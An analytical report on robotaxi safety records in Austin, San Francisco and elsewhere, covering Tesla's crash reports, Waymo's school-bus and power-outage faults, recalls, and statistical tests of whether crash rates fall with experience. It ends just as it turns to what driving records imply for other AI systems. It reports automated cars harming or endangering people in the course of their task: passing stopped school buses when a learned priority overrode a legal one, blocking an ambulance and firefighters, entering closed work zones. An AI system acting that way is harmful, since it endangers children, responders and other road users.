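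Waymo is a better comparison for minor contact because it files under the same rule in the same city. It reported about 50 incidents in Austin over the same months. Its cars had already driven 6.34 million miles there by September 2025, according to *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). Even if Waymo drove only 6 million miles during those months, its rate would be about 8 incidents per million miles, less than half of Tesla's. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. But the gap would nearly disappear if Tesla's cars drove as many unpaid miles as paid ones.

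### What Tesla had redacted

Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could sort the crashes this way in February, because Tesla had marked every narrative as confidential, arguing that publication would cause it financial harm. According to Electrek, every other company then filing reports on automated driving systems described its crashes. Tesla had also amended a July 2025 report five months after the crash. The original report listed only property damage, and the amended one added an injury that led to a hospital visit.

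In May 2026 Tesla refiled all 17 of its reports with the narratives included. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorted them by what made contact:

| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | A truck ran into the back of it at a stop sign; a city bus scraped its side at a red light |
| The Tesla made contact while driving itself | 7 | It hit a chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole and a dog |
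| A remote operator was driving | 2 | One drove over a kerb into a metal fence, the other into a construction barricade |

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. That is fair if the dog that ran into the road is treated as the party at fault in its crash. The conclusion looks stronger if the remote operators' crashes don't count against the software, but a passenger has no reason to make that distinction. All 17 crashes belong in a comparison with human crash rates, because those rates include crashes regardless of fault.

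The crash that led to the hospital visit was one of the ambiguous cases. The Tesla stopped in a right-turn lane to yield, then crept forward at 2 mph, and an SUV rear-ended it. The safety monitor later reported pain. The SUV's driver was probably at fault, but Electrek asks whether overly cautious driving by the robotaxi contributes to such crashes.

### Safety monitors and remote operators

All 17 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car. The monitors presumably prevented other crashes, but Tesla doesn't publish how often they stepped in. If they prevented one crash for every one that happened, the rate without them would have been twice as high.

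The cars that later ran without monitors give a partial check on how much the monitors had mattered. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million, compared with 17.5 per million for the first 14 crashes with monitors. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the crash rate shows no sign of the jump we would expect if monitors had been preventing most crashes. This doesn't prove that the monitors were unnecessary, because Tesla chose when and where to remove them, at first running a single car at a time in a small part of Austin, and the software had changed in the meantime. The driverless mileage may also include empty trips that the earlier paid mileage left out.

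Remote operators can take control of Tesla's driverless cars, and they were driving in five of the company's 43 crashes by September 2026. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. In Houston in May, the software failed on a dead-end street, and the operator trying to get the car out drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

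Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because the reports contain only crashes. No one can tell how risky remote interventions are unless Tesla publishes the number that succeeded. The five crashes do show that Tesla relies on remote driving. Waymo told a senator in February 2026 that its remote staff give the car guidance but don't drive it. Waymo has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training.

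### Claims in mid-2026 that at-fault crashes had stopped

Tesla's monthly crash reports are too few to show a trend. In early 2026, new crashes fell from five in one monthly filing to one in the next. Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) noted that an ice storm had shut the service for several days. Even with equal mileage in both months, six crashes would split at least that unevenly by chance about 22% of the time.

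The only new report in June described a stopped car that another driver had hit from behind. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running* attributed the low crash total to the fleet's small size, while Tesla's supporters treated it as a sign of safety. Independent trackers had seen only 31 Tesla robotaxis on the road in the previous week, 14 of them without monitors, although Tesla had permits for 42 driverless cars in Texas. The number without monitors had peaked at 25 in late April.

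A month without an at-fault crash would not have been unusual even if the fleet had not shrunk. Tesla's software or its remote operators had caused about eight crashes in the nine months to March, not counting the dog, or slightly under one a month. At that rate, about 41% of months would have no such crash, or 64% if the cars drove half as much.

The next batch of reports ended the clean run, with four crashes from May and June, including the one with the tree stump in Houston. In Dallas, a Tesla turning into a parking lot drove into a thin metal chain across the entrance, as another had done in Austin eight months earlier. In the other two crashes, reversing vehicles hit the Teslas.

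Two days after Electrek described those reports, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" means police-reportable, human drivers would have had about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, and an equally safe fleet would have had none about 21% of the time. Even with no such crashes, Tesla's true rate could have been as high as 9.7 per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

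### The driverless record to September 2026

Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead says crashes rose faster than miles, but combining its mileage figure with Tesla's suggests the opposite. If the 380,000-mile figure covers driving up to late July, there were about nine crashes in that distance, or 24 per million miles, and 15 in the next 1.6 million miles, or 9 per million. If it covers driving only up to the end of June, the rate fell from 16 per million miles to 11, a drop that chance could easily explain.

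The fleet was also changing quickly. In October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), in a file on a petition about speeding in school zones, estimated the fleet at 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, including Cybercabs. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, found that four of the Cybercab's eight crashes involved driverless cars. The other four involved supervised versions with steering wheels, so dividing all eight by the driverless miles would overstate the driverless crash rate.

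Motorhead counts one injury crash among the 24 driverless crashes. It may be the one described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at 29 mph and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care.

Whether one injury crash in nearly 2 million miles is a good result depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. At Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had 6.5 over the same distance, and the chance of their having one or none would be about 1%. At the rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues calculated from police records in four urban areas, human drivers would have had three, and the chance would be 20%. Tesla's rate of about 0.5 is almost the same as that of Waymo's cars in Austin, but Waymo's rate is based on about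 11 injury crashes in 21 million miles. With only one crash, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8.

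## Faults shared by a whole fleet: school buses and a power cut

A human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so a correction can reach all of them within days, but so can a new fault. In autumn 2025, a software release led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. That December, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars waiting at dark traffic lights, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Neither problem had a visible effect on Waymo's crash rate.

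Rare faults show up sooner in a large fleet. Suppose a fault appears once every 10 million miles on average. It would take about 135 years to appear at Waymo's 2020 pace of 74,000 driverless miles a year, but two and a half weeks at the 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week. Waymo would still have to notice the pattern, find the cause and correct it without introducing another fault.

Such corrections often involve a recall, which for a robotaxi company usually means a software update and a report to NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, so it may fix every car before filing the report.

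### The school-bus fault

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its warning signals on, and stay stopped. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

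Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, after such events became more frequent. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected cars so that they would prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. It finished eight weeks after the first known case. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

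FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Austin school district dates the violations earlier, to the first week of classes in August. Waymo's software release did not reach most cars until mid-September, so the August violations must have involved either the first few cars to receive it or a different cause. Bus drivers hadn't reported any of the violations. District staff found them by reviewing bus video after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta and NHTSA opened an investigation.

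Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by 20 November, or 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when the car drove on. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

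The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours students travel to and from school. Waymo declined, saying it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Testing a release on a few cars first would probably not have exposed the fault. Waymo's fleet drove about 2.4 million miles a week in the summer of 2025. At that pace, 12 citations in the nine weeks after mid-September amount to about one per 1.8 million miles, so a 100,000-mile trial would have had about a 5% chance of producing even one.

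### Violations after the fix

The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in eight weeks. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the earlier rate would have produced 7.5 violations, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The Austin figures therefore don't show whether the update helped.

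At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped correctly on 12 January for a bus picking up students in Austin, then sent the company's remote staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

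The car's software had detected that it might need to wait, but the human check caused the violation. The November update could not have prevented that mistake, because it changed how the software weighted the car's priorities, not what remote staff told the car.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix could still have reduced violations per mile, because the period after it could be as long as a year, compared with two or three months before it, and the fleet was growing quickly.

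Only NHTSA and Waymo can calculate that rate, because the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article about the NHTSA filing on the news site Bot Mutiny. The query could still lead to a new or wider recall. The NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, also remains open.

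Austin's school buses recorded thousands of these violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. If the total were 2,400, Waymo's 24 would be 1% of it. To test Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers, we would also need to know how often each meets a stopped bus, and nobody has published that.

### The power cut in San Francisco

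On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software could evidently handle the intersections, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

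A small rise in requests can cause a long queue. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. Few cars wait long if 8 requests arrive each minute, but if 12 arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute and reaches 120 after an hour. The next car then waits 12 minutes, blocking traffic behind it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

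Waymo (2026) told state regulators in January that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. In that time, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without help. Some of these had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Waymo says requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and it suspended service at 5:55 pm. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

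The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is less favourable. It describes a Waymo blocking firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before Waymo noticed a surge in requests. Another Waymo blocked the ambulance, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to a separate fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them in total, most of it on hold. The city had records of first responders moving at least four cars by hand, but Waymo knew of two.

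The city estimates that staff had to retrieve up to 64 cars, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts the number at 63 or more. California's new immobilization reports would cover cars like these, but not the roughly 1,500 stops that ended without anyone moving the car.

Waymo announced software updates within three days. By 30 January, within six weeks of the power cut, it had an alert for sudden jumps in cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there ask for help less often. San Francisco says cars also stopped on the days after 20 December, while parts of the city were still without power. The updates may work well in another power cut, but they would help less in an earthquake that damaged roads or phone networks. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies. Waymo told the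 regulators that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for them to address in their new rules.

### How long other fixes took

| Problem | First known incident | Time to fix | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, rounding error | October 2021 | Corrected straight after the crash | None known |
| Waymo, chains, gates and similar barriers | 2022 | About two years | None known |
| Waymo, school buses | September 2025, or August by the district's account | Eight weeks from Waymo's date | Yes, by January 2026 |
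| Waymo, power cut | December 2025 | Within six weeks | More stops over the next few days |
| Waymo, child struck in Santa Monica | January 2026 | No fix known | Not applicable |
| Waymo, flooded roads | April 2026 | Temporary limits the same day | None known |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | By June 2026 | Not known; update began 16 June | Yes, by November 2026 |

The barrier recall in May 2025 covered about 1,200 Waymo cars. Waymo had released the corrected software the previous November. The correction helped only Waymo's fleet, and Tesla's robotaxis later drove into chains across parking lot entrances in Austin and Dallas.

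Pony.ai got its California permit back by late 2022, according to the California State Assembly paper, but lost it again for a time over safety violations by the drivers supervising its tests, a problem with how it ran those tests that the code fix had not solved.

Waymo responded fastest to the flooding problem because it didn't have to change how the cars drive. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road on 20 April 2026, and the company later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood, according to NHTSA's recall file (2026). It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

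The construction-zone problem came back. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway work zones at speed because the software either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim also overrode a more important one. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

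In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

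On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. It isn't yet clear whether the collision resulted from a software fault shared by the whole fleet or from a situation in which no car could have stopped in time.

### Why crash rates barely register these faults

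A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, and neither does a car that blocks an ambulance, even if the patient suffers from the delay. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so even crashes in the freeway work zones would not have counted.

Even a fault that injures someone is hard to detect from the injury rate. At the fleet's lifetime rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 34 injury crashes between April and June 2026. If a school-bus fault had caused one more, the rate would have risen by 3%. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about six in either direction, so nobody could have noticed the difference. Engineers and investigators find such faults by looking at individual events, as the school district did with its videos.

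### Crashes that come in clusters

The usual confidence interval assumes that crashes are independent, but incidents during the power cut were not, because it affected hundreds of cars with the same software and remote staff. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. If such incidents were independent and averaged six a Saturday, the chance of 42 or more would be less than one in a billion billion.

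Clustering also makes a crash rate less certain than it looks. With 40 independent crashes in 100 million miles, the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.54 crashes per million miles. If the 40 crashes instead came in ten groups of four, each group with a single cause, there would be only ten independent events, and the interval would run from 0.19 to 0.74. For groups of equal size, the interval widens by a factor of roughly the square root of the group size.

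Even the wider interval can be wrong if the worst cluster hasn't happened yet. A hypothetical fleet drives a billion miles a year and has ten serious crashes in a normal year. About once every five years, a shared fault causes 100 more in a single day. The fleet's long-run rate is therefore 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. But about 82% of years have no such fault, and the data from a typical one of those years give a rate of 0.01 with an interval of 0.005 to 0.018, which excludes the long-run rate.

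The hypothetical fleet would still do much better than human drivers, whose baseline on Waymo's streets is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The shared fault would have to cause about 1,000 serious crashes every five years to cancel that advantage. Nothing in Waymo's record comes close to that, but few of its software releases have been in use during a citywide emergency.

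## Whether crash rates have fallen with experience

If Waymo can correct a fault in every car within weeks, its crash rate should fall as the fleet drives more. Its injury crash rate was 16% lower in the latest 144 million driverless miles than in the first 127 million. But a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Also, nearly all of the drop came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo had expanded into quieter places.

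No other fleet has a record long enough for this test. Cruise published too little mileage, Tesla's robotaxis have had too few crashes, and the falling crash rate of cars using Tesla's driver assistance reflects the driver as well as the software.

### Waymo's rates, period by period

Waymo publishes lifetime totals, which are slow to show change because they include all the old miles. Subtracting one release's totals from the next gives the miles and crashes in between. Waymo's city rates for September 2025 imply a lifetime total of 94 injury crashes, and those for June 2026 imply 183. Its rounded overall rate for June 2026 implies 182.

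| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.36 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |
| All since September 2025 | 144.2 | 89 | 0.62 | 41 | 0.28 |

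The later injury rate is 0.84 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 0.62 to 1.13. The rate of crashes in which any airbag opened fell by only 7%, with an even wider range. The latest quarter had the lowest injury rate, but chance alone typically moves a count of 27 by about five in either direction, and the rate had risen the quarter before.

These counts are slightly imprecise. If Waymo learns months later that someone was hurt in an old crash, subtraction puts that crash in the wrong period. Atlanta's whole record also enters the totals in the first quarter of 2026, although it began earlier. Without Atlanta, the later rate is 0.60 instead of 0.62.

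When Waymo released the March 2026 data, it stressed the "consistency of safety performance" as its service grew, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Waymo does not describe this record as improvement.

### Fitting the learning curve

On a learning curve, a fleet's lifetime number of crashes is proportional to its cumulative miles raised to the power 1 − *b*. Dividing one lifetime total by another therefore leaves *b* as the only unknown:

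183 / 94 = (271.3 / 127.2)^(1 − b)

Taking logarithms gives 1 − *b* = 0.88, so *b* is 0.12 and the crash rate falls by 8% with each doubling of miles. Fitting all four releases together gives a *b* of 0.13, or 9% per doubling. The 95% range runs from a 19% fall to a 5% rise, so the data are compatible with either slow learning or no learning.

Even if the 9% figure is right, the crash rate would now fall slowly because the fleet has already driven so many miles. Halving it would take nearly eight more doublings of mileage, or about 56 billion miles.

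Earlier figures could narrow the range, because mileage doubled many times within the first few million miles. Kusano and colleagues found an injury rate of 0.41 per million miles in the first 7.14 million, against 2.80 for human drivers. Adding that figure to the fit reduces the fall to about 3% per doubling, because the rate then appears to have started low and risen. But the figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.23.

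The definition of an injury crash has also changed since then. In October 2024, Waymo added six older crashes to its injury count. If all six happened in the first 7.14 million miles, the early rate was 1.26 per million miles rather than 0.41, and the fitted decline becomes 10% per doubling.

A larger early sample gives better evidence of learning. Waymo (2024) reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 22 million miles. Given the human baseline Waymo was using at about that time, 2.97 crashes per million miles, that implies roughly 18 crashes. Adding the six makes 24, or 1.1 per million miles. The rate over the next 105 million miles was 0.67. A curve fitted to these figures falls by 11% with each doubling of experience, with a range of 2% to 18%. A fall this clear would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

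That result depends on a count reconstructed from a rounded percentage. Without the six added crashes, the fall is 7% per doubling and chance could explain it. Airbag crashes, which require less judgement to count, show no such decline. The same 2024 release implies about five in the first 22 million miles, or 0.23 per million miles. The rate was 0.32 over the next 105 million miles and has been 0.28 since.

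An example in Waymo's answers to common questions, which uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, is probably not a reliable point for measuring a trend. The total was 39 at 127 million miles, so the rate would have dropped from 0.48 to 0.09 crashes per million miles and then tripled. A difference in how Waymo compiled the counts is far more likely than such a swing in the driving.

### The IIHS figures for 2023 and 2024

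Teoh and colleagues at IIHS applied one definition to every year of their study, which makes their rates easier to compare over time. These are Waymo's driverless rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, all areas | 1.75 | 1.18 | −33% |
| Police-reportable, Phoenix | 1.53 | 0.96 | −37% |
| Police-reportable, San Francisco | 2.44 | 1.41 | −42% |
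| Injury, all areas | 0.66 | 0.20 | −70% |

The overall crash rate fell less than the rate in either Phoenix or San Francisco because San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate was higher, grew from about a quarter to a third of its miles. A fleet that expands into cities where it crashes more often can therefore improve in every city while its overall rate barely changes.

The overall rates come from only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between them about 20% of the time. Even with the two cities kept apart, that probability is still nearly 10%. A learning curve fitted to the whole IIHS study period falls by about 11% per doubling, with a range from a 25% fall to a 9% rise.

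The more impressive drop in the injury crash rate is based on only six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. If the seven crashes with injuries of unknown severity all happened in 2024, including them would raise that year's rate from 0.20 to 0.38, and the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

Earlier data add little. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. That fits a decline from 2 to 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but it is also compatible with a true early rate anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% advantage over human drivers with 64% in a 2017 study of Google's cars and 55% in Kusano and colleagues' early study. They conclude that Waymo is "maintaining a level of safety" as its technology develops and its territory grows.

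### Serious crashes

All three serious crashes that Waymo counts happened in its first 127 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 3.4 more in the next 144 million miles, including about two in the first half of 2026, but Waymo counted none. If the underlying rate had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance of all three falling in the earlier period.

The September cut-off also makes the later miles look safer than they were, because the motorcyclist's death in Tempe happened only two weeks before it. Police reports for some later cases may still be pending.

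The lull in serious-injury crashes has probably ended. Between July and mid-November 2026, five Waymo cars were in crashes with reportedly serious injuries, over roughly 80 million miles. If the police confirm all five, the rate for those months would be about 0.06 per million miles, more than double the rate before September 2025. This is weak evidence of a rise, because two of the five cars were in the same crash in Phoenix. Still, the rate shows no sign of a steady fall.

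### Quieter roads and harder cities

Splitting the injury crashes by area shows where the 16% came from. The number of crashes is in brackets:

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.88 (34) | 0.48 (21) |
| Phoenix | 0.58 (33) | 0.53 (19) |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (23) | 0.84 (35) |
| Austin | 0.63 (4) | 0.48 (7) |
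| Atlanta | no figure | 0.81 (7) |
| All except the Bay Area | 0.68 (60) | 0.68 (68) |

The Bay Area rate fell by 45%, while the combined rate everywhere else stayed at 0.68. Waymo's human baseline, which estimates how often human drivers would crash on the roads its cars use, was 7.91 for the Bay Area miles up to September 2025. Later releases imply a baseline of about 5.6 for the miles since then, which is 29% lower. Much of the improvement in the Bay Area therefore probably came from driving on easier streets.

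For the whole fleet, the implied human baseline is 9% lower for the later miles than for the earlier ones. Waymo's injury rate fell by 16%, but only by about 8% relative to that baseline. The adjusted figure is approximate because the baseline can also change when Waymo updates its data on human drivers.

Expansion into other cities, by contrast, tended to raise the overall injury rate. Phoenix, where Waymo's injury rate has been low, provided 44% of the miles up to September 2025 but 25% afterwards, while the share driven in Los Angeles grew. If each city's earlier rate had continued, the later miles outside Atlanta would have included about 106 injury crashes. There were 82, or 23% fewer. Chance would produce a difference that large about 10% of the time.

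Waymo's growth in Los Angeles hid some improvement, and its growth in the quieter parts of the Bay Area made improvement look larger than it was. Waymo publishes its mileage for small areas of each city, so a researcher could remove most of both effects by comparing crash rates on the same streets at two dates.

### A floor set by other drivers

Even a perfect driver would sometimes be hit from behind at red lights. If most of the remaining crashes are of this kind, the overall crash rate could level off even as the software keeps improving.

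Waymo's releases sort most injury crashes by type, which allows a rough test. Its cars have less control over rear-end and secondary crashes than over all the other types, such as intersection, pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes.

| Type of injury crash | To September 2025, per million miles | October 2025 to June 2026, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end and secondary | 0.41 (52) | 0.41 (59) |
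| All other listed types | 0.28 (36) | 0.14 (20) |

Crashes that usually begin with someone else's mistake did not become rarer, but the rest halved. This pattern fits a curve with a floor:

rate = floor + a × (cumulative miles)^(−b)

If the floor is 0.41, the part of the crash rate above it has fallen by about 25% with each doubling of experience, compared with 9% for the whole rate.

The halving is less certain than it looks in the table. Waymo's type tables leave out 16 of the 183 crashes. If those all belonged with the other types, the rate fell from 0.33 to 0.21, or 18% per doubling, and chance would produce such a drop about 7% of the time. The quieter Bay Area roads must also account for some of the drop. The crashes were grouped this way after the counts were known, which makes it easier to find a pattern that is due to chance.

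Understanding AI reviewed the 38 Waymo crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Only one was clearly Waymo's fault, and avoiding it would have lowered the count by about 3%. This supports the idea that crash rates can fall only so far as the cars improve, though smoother braking may prevent some rear-end crashes by giving the driver behind more time to react.

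### Learning before the first driverless mile

Waymo may also have done most of its learning before it removed the safety monitors. The company says it tests each new version of its software against set criteria before release. By 2020, it had already spent years on supervised driving and simulation. If so, its crash rate should have been low from the start.

The early record is consistent with this. Kusano and colleagues' injury rate for the first 7.14 million miles was 85% below the human rate. If all six crashes that Waymo added later belong in that period, the rate was still 55% below. By contrast, a fleet whose rate matched Waymo's human baseline at one million miles and fell to 0.62 by about 200 million would have needed to improve by roughly 21% per doubling of miles, slightly faster than is consistent with Waymo's releases.

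If the software learned as much from a billion simulated miles as from a billion real ones, the 144 million miles since September 2025 would be only about a sixth of a doubling in experience, and the crash rate would probably not have changed much.

### New vehicles, new rules and departing companies

A new vehicle can undo some of what a fleet has learned, as seems to have happened when Waymo's disengagement rate jumped in 2021. Nobody outside the company can test this with crash data, because Waymo combines all its vehicles and software versions in one rate. Waymo explains that smaller groups would give less certain results, and that researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, such as several manufacturers' automatic braking systems. Uncertainty was a good reason to pool the data at 7 million miles, but it is a weaker one at 271 million, when a version with 50 million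 miles would have about 30 injury crashes. Waymo acknowledges that more mileage will allow studies of shorter periods.

Changes in federal reporting probably explain little of the trend. Waymo expects the June 2025 rule to have no effect on its counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, because companies must still report all of them. However, Waymo stopped comparing its count of all contact crashes with a human baseline, because the new rule treats crashes differently depending on whether the car hit something or another vehicle hit it.

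Waymo's advertised reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers rose from 73% in its 2024 release to 82% in its 2026 release. Between the two releases, the company changed both its human baseline and how it counted injuries, so the percentages alone can't show how much the driving improved.

The industry's crash rate can fall because a company leaves. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars in 2023 and none in 2024, after Cruise had shut down its driverless service. If Cruise drove 4 million driverless miles in 2023, the combined rate for Cruise and Waymo that year was about 4.1 crashes per million miles. It would then have fallen by 71% to 1.18 in 2024, when only Waymo was left, which is more than twice the fall in Waymo's own rate.

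### Early cars and airlines

About 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 1921, compared with the 1.09 that RAND used as the national rate for 2013. Americans had driven very roughly 300 billion miles in total by 1921 and about 118 trillion by 2013, so the total had doubled between eight and nine times. The death rate therefore fell by around 30% per doubling.

If Waymo's injury rate had followed that curve, the fleet would have had about 42 injury crashes after September 2025. It had 89, which rules out learning at that pace.

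But the two measures differ too much for this to count against Waymo. Road deaths fell partly because seat belts, stronger cars and better medical care helped people survive crashes, which would not lower a count of injury crashes. Drink-driving laws and safer roads also reduced deaths, and neither depends on drivers accumulating miles. The national figure also starts when driving was extremely dangerous, while Waymo started well below the human crash rate. The fall was not permanent either, since the US death rate was higher than 1.09 in every year from 2015 to 2023.

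Early airline travel also became much safer, but its record doesn't provide a comparable figure for how much the risk fell with each doubling of experience. Airlines usually measured deaths per passenger-mile. Most crashes happen near take-off or landing, so that rate falls as flights get longer, even if each flight is just as likely to crash. When the industry was small, a single accident could also change its death rate for the whole year.

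### How many more miles would settle the question

If Waymo's injury rate really falls by 9% with each doubling of total miles driven, the rate after the first 127 million miles should be 22% below the earlier rate by the time the total reaches about 510 million. There would then be a roughly even chance that the difference was statistically significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about a billion miles.

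At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 510 million miles in late summer 2027 and a billion in early 2030, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. The early record limits how precisely a change can be measured, because its 94 crashes leave the early crash rate uncertain by about 20% in either direction, however far the cars drive from now on. Measuring the slope to within 2 percentage points per doubling of mileage would take about 6.5 billion miles, even if the exact mileage at each crash were known.

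These estimates assume that the roads and the counting rules stay the same, which they haven't so far. Looking at specific crash types gives a quicker test. In its first 271 million miles, Waymo had 56 injury crashes other than rear-end and secondary crashes. If the rate of those crashes is falling by 25% with each doubling of total miles driven, the next 271 million miles should bring about 28 more, compared with about 56 if Waymo's cars have not been learning to avoid them. At the current pace, Waymo will have driven those miles by autumn 2027.

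## What the driving record can say about other AI systems

Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do, and few other AI systems have such a long public record. It is tempting to treat that record as a forecast for AI in general. The full argument would run like this:

1. Automated cars are AI systems, and they resemble other AI systems in the ways that matter.
2. The harm they do per mile stayed low, or fell, as their use grew.
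3. Whatever kept it low would also work for other AI systems.
4. Other AI systems can therefore be expected to build up similar records.

### How much cars resemble other AI systems

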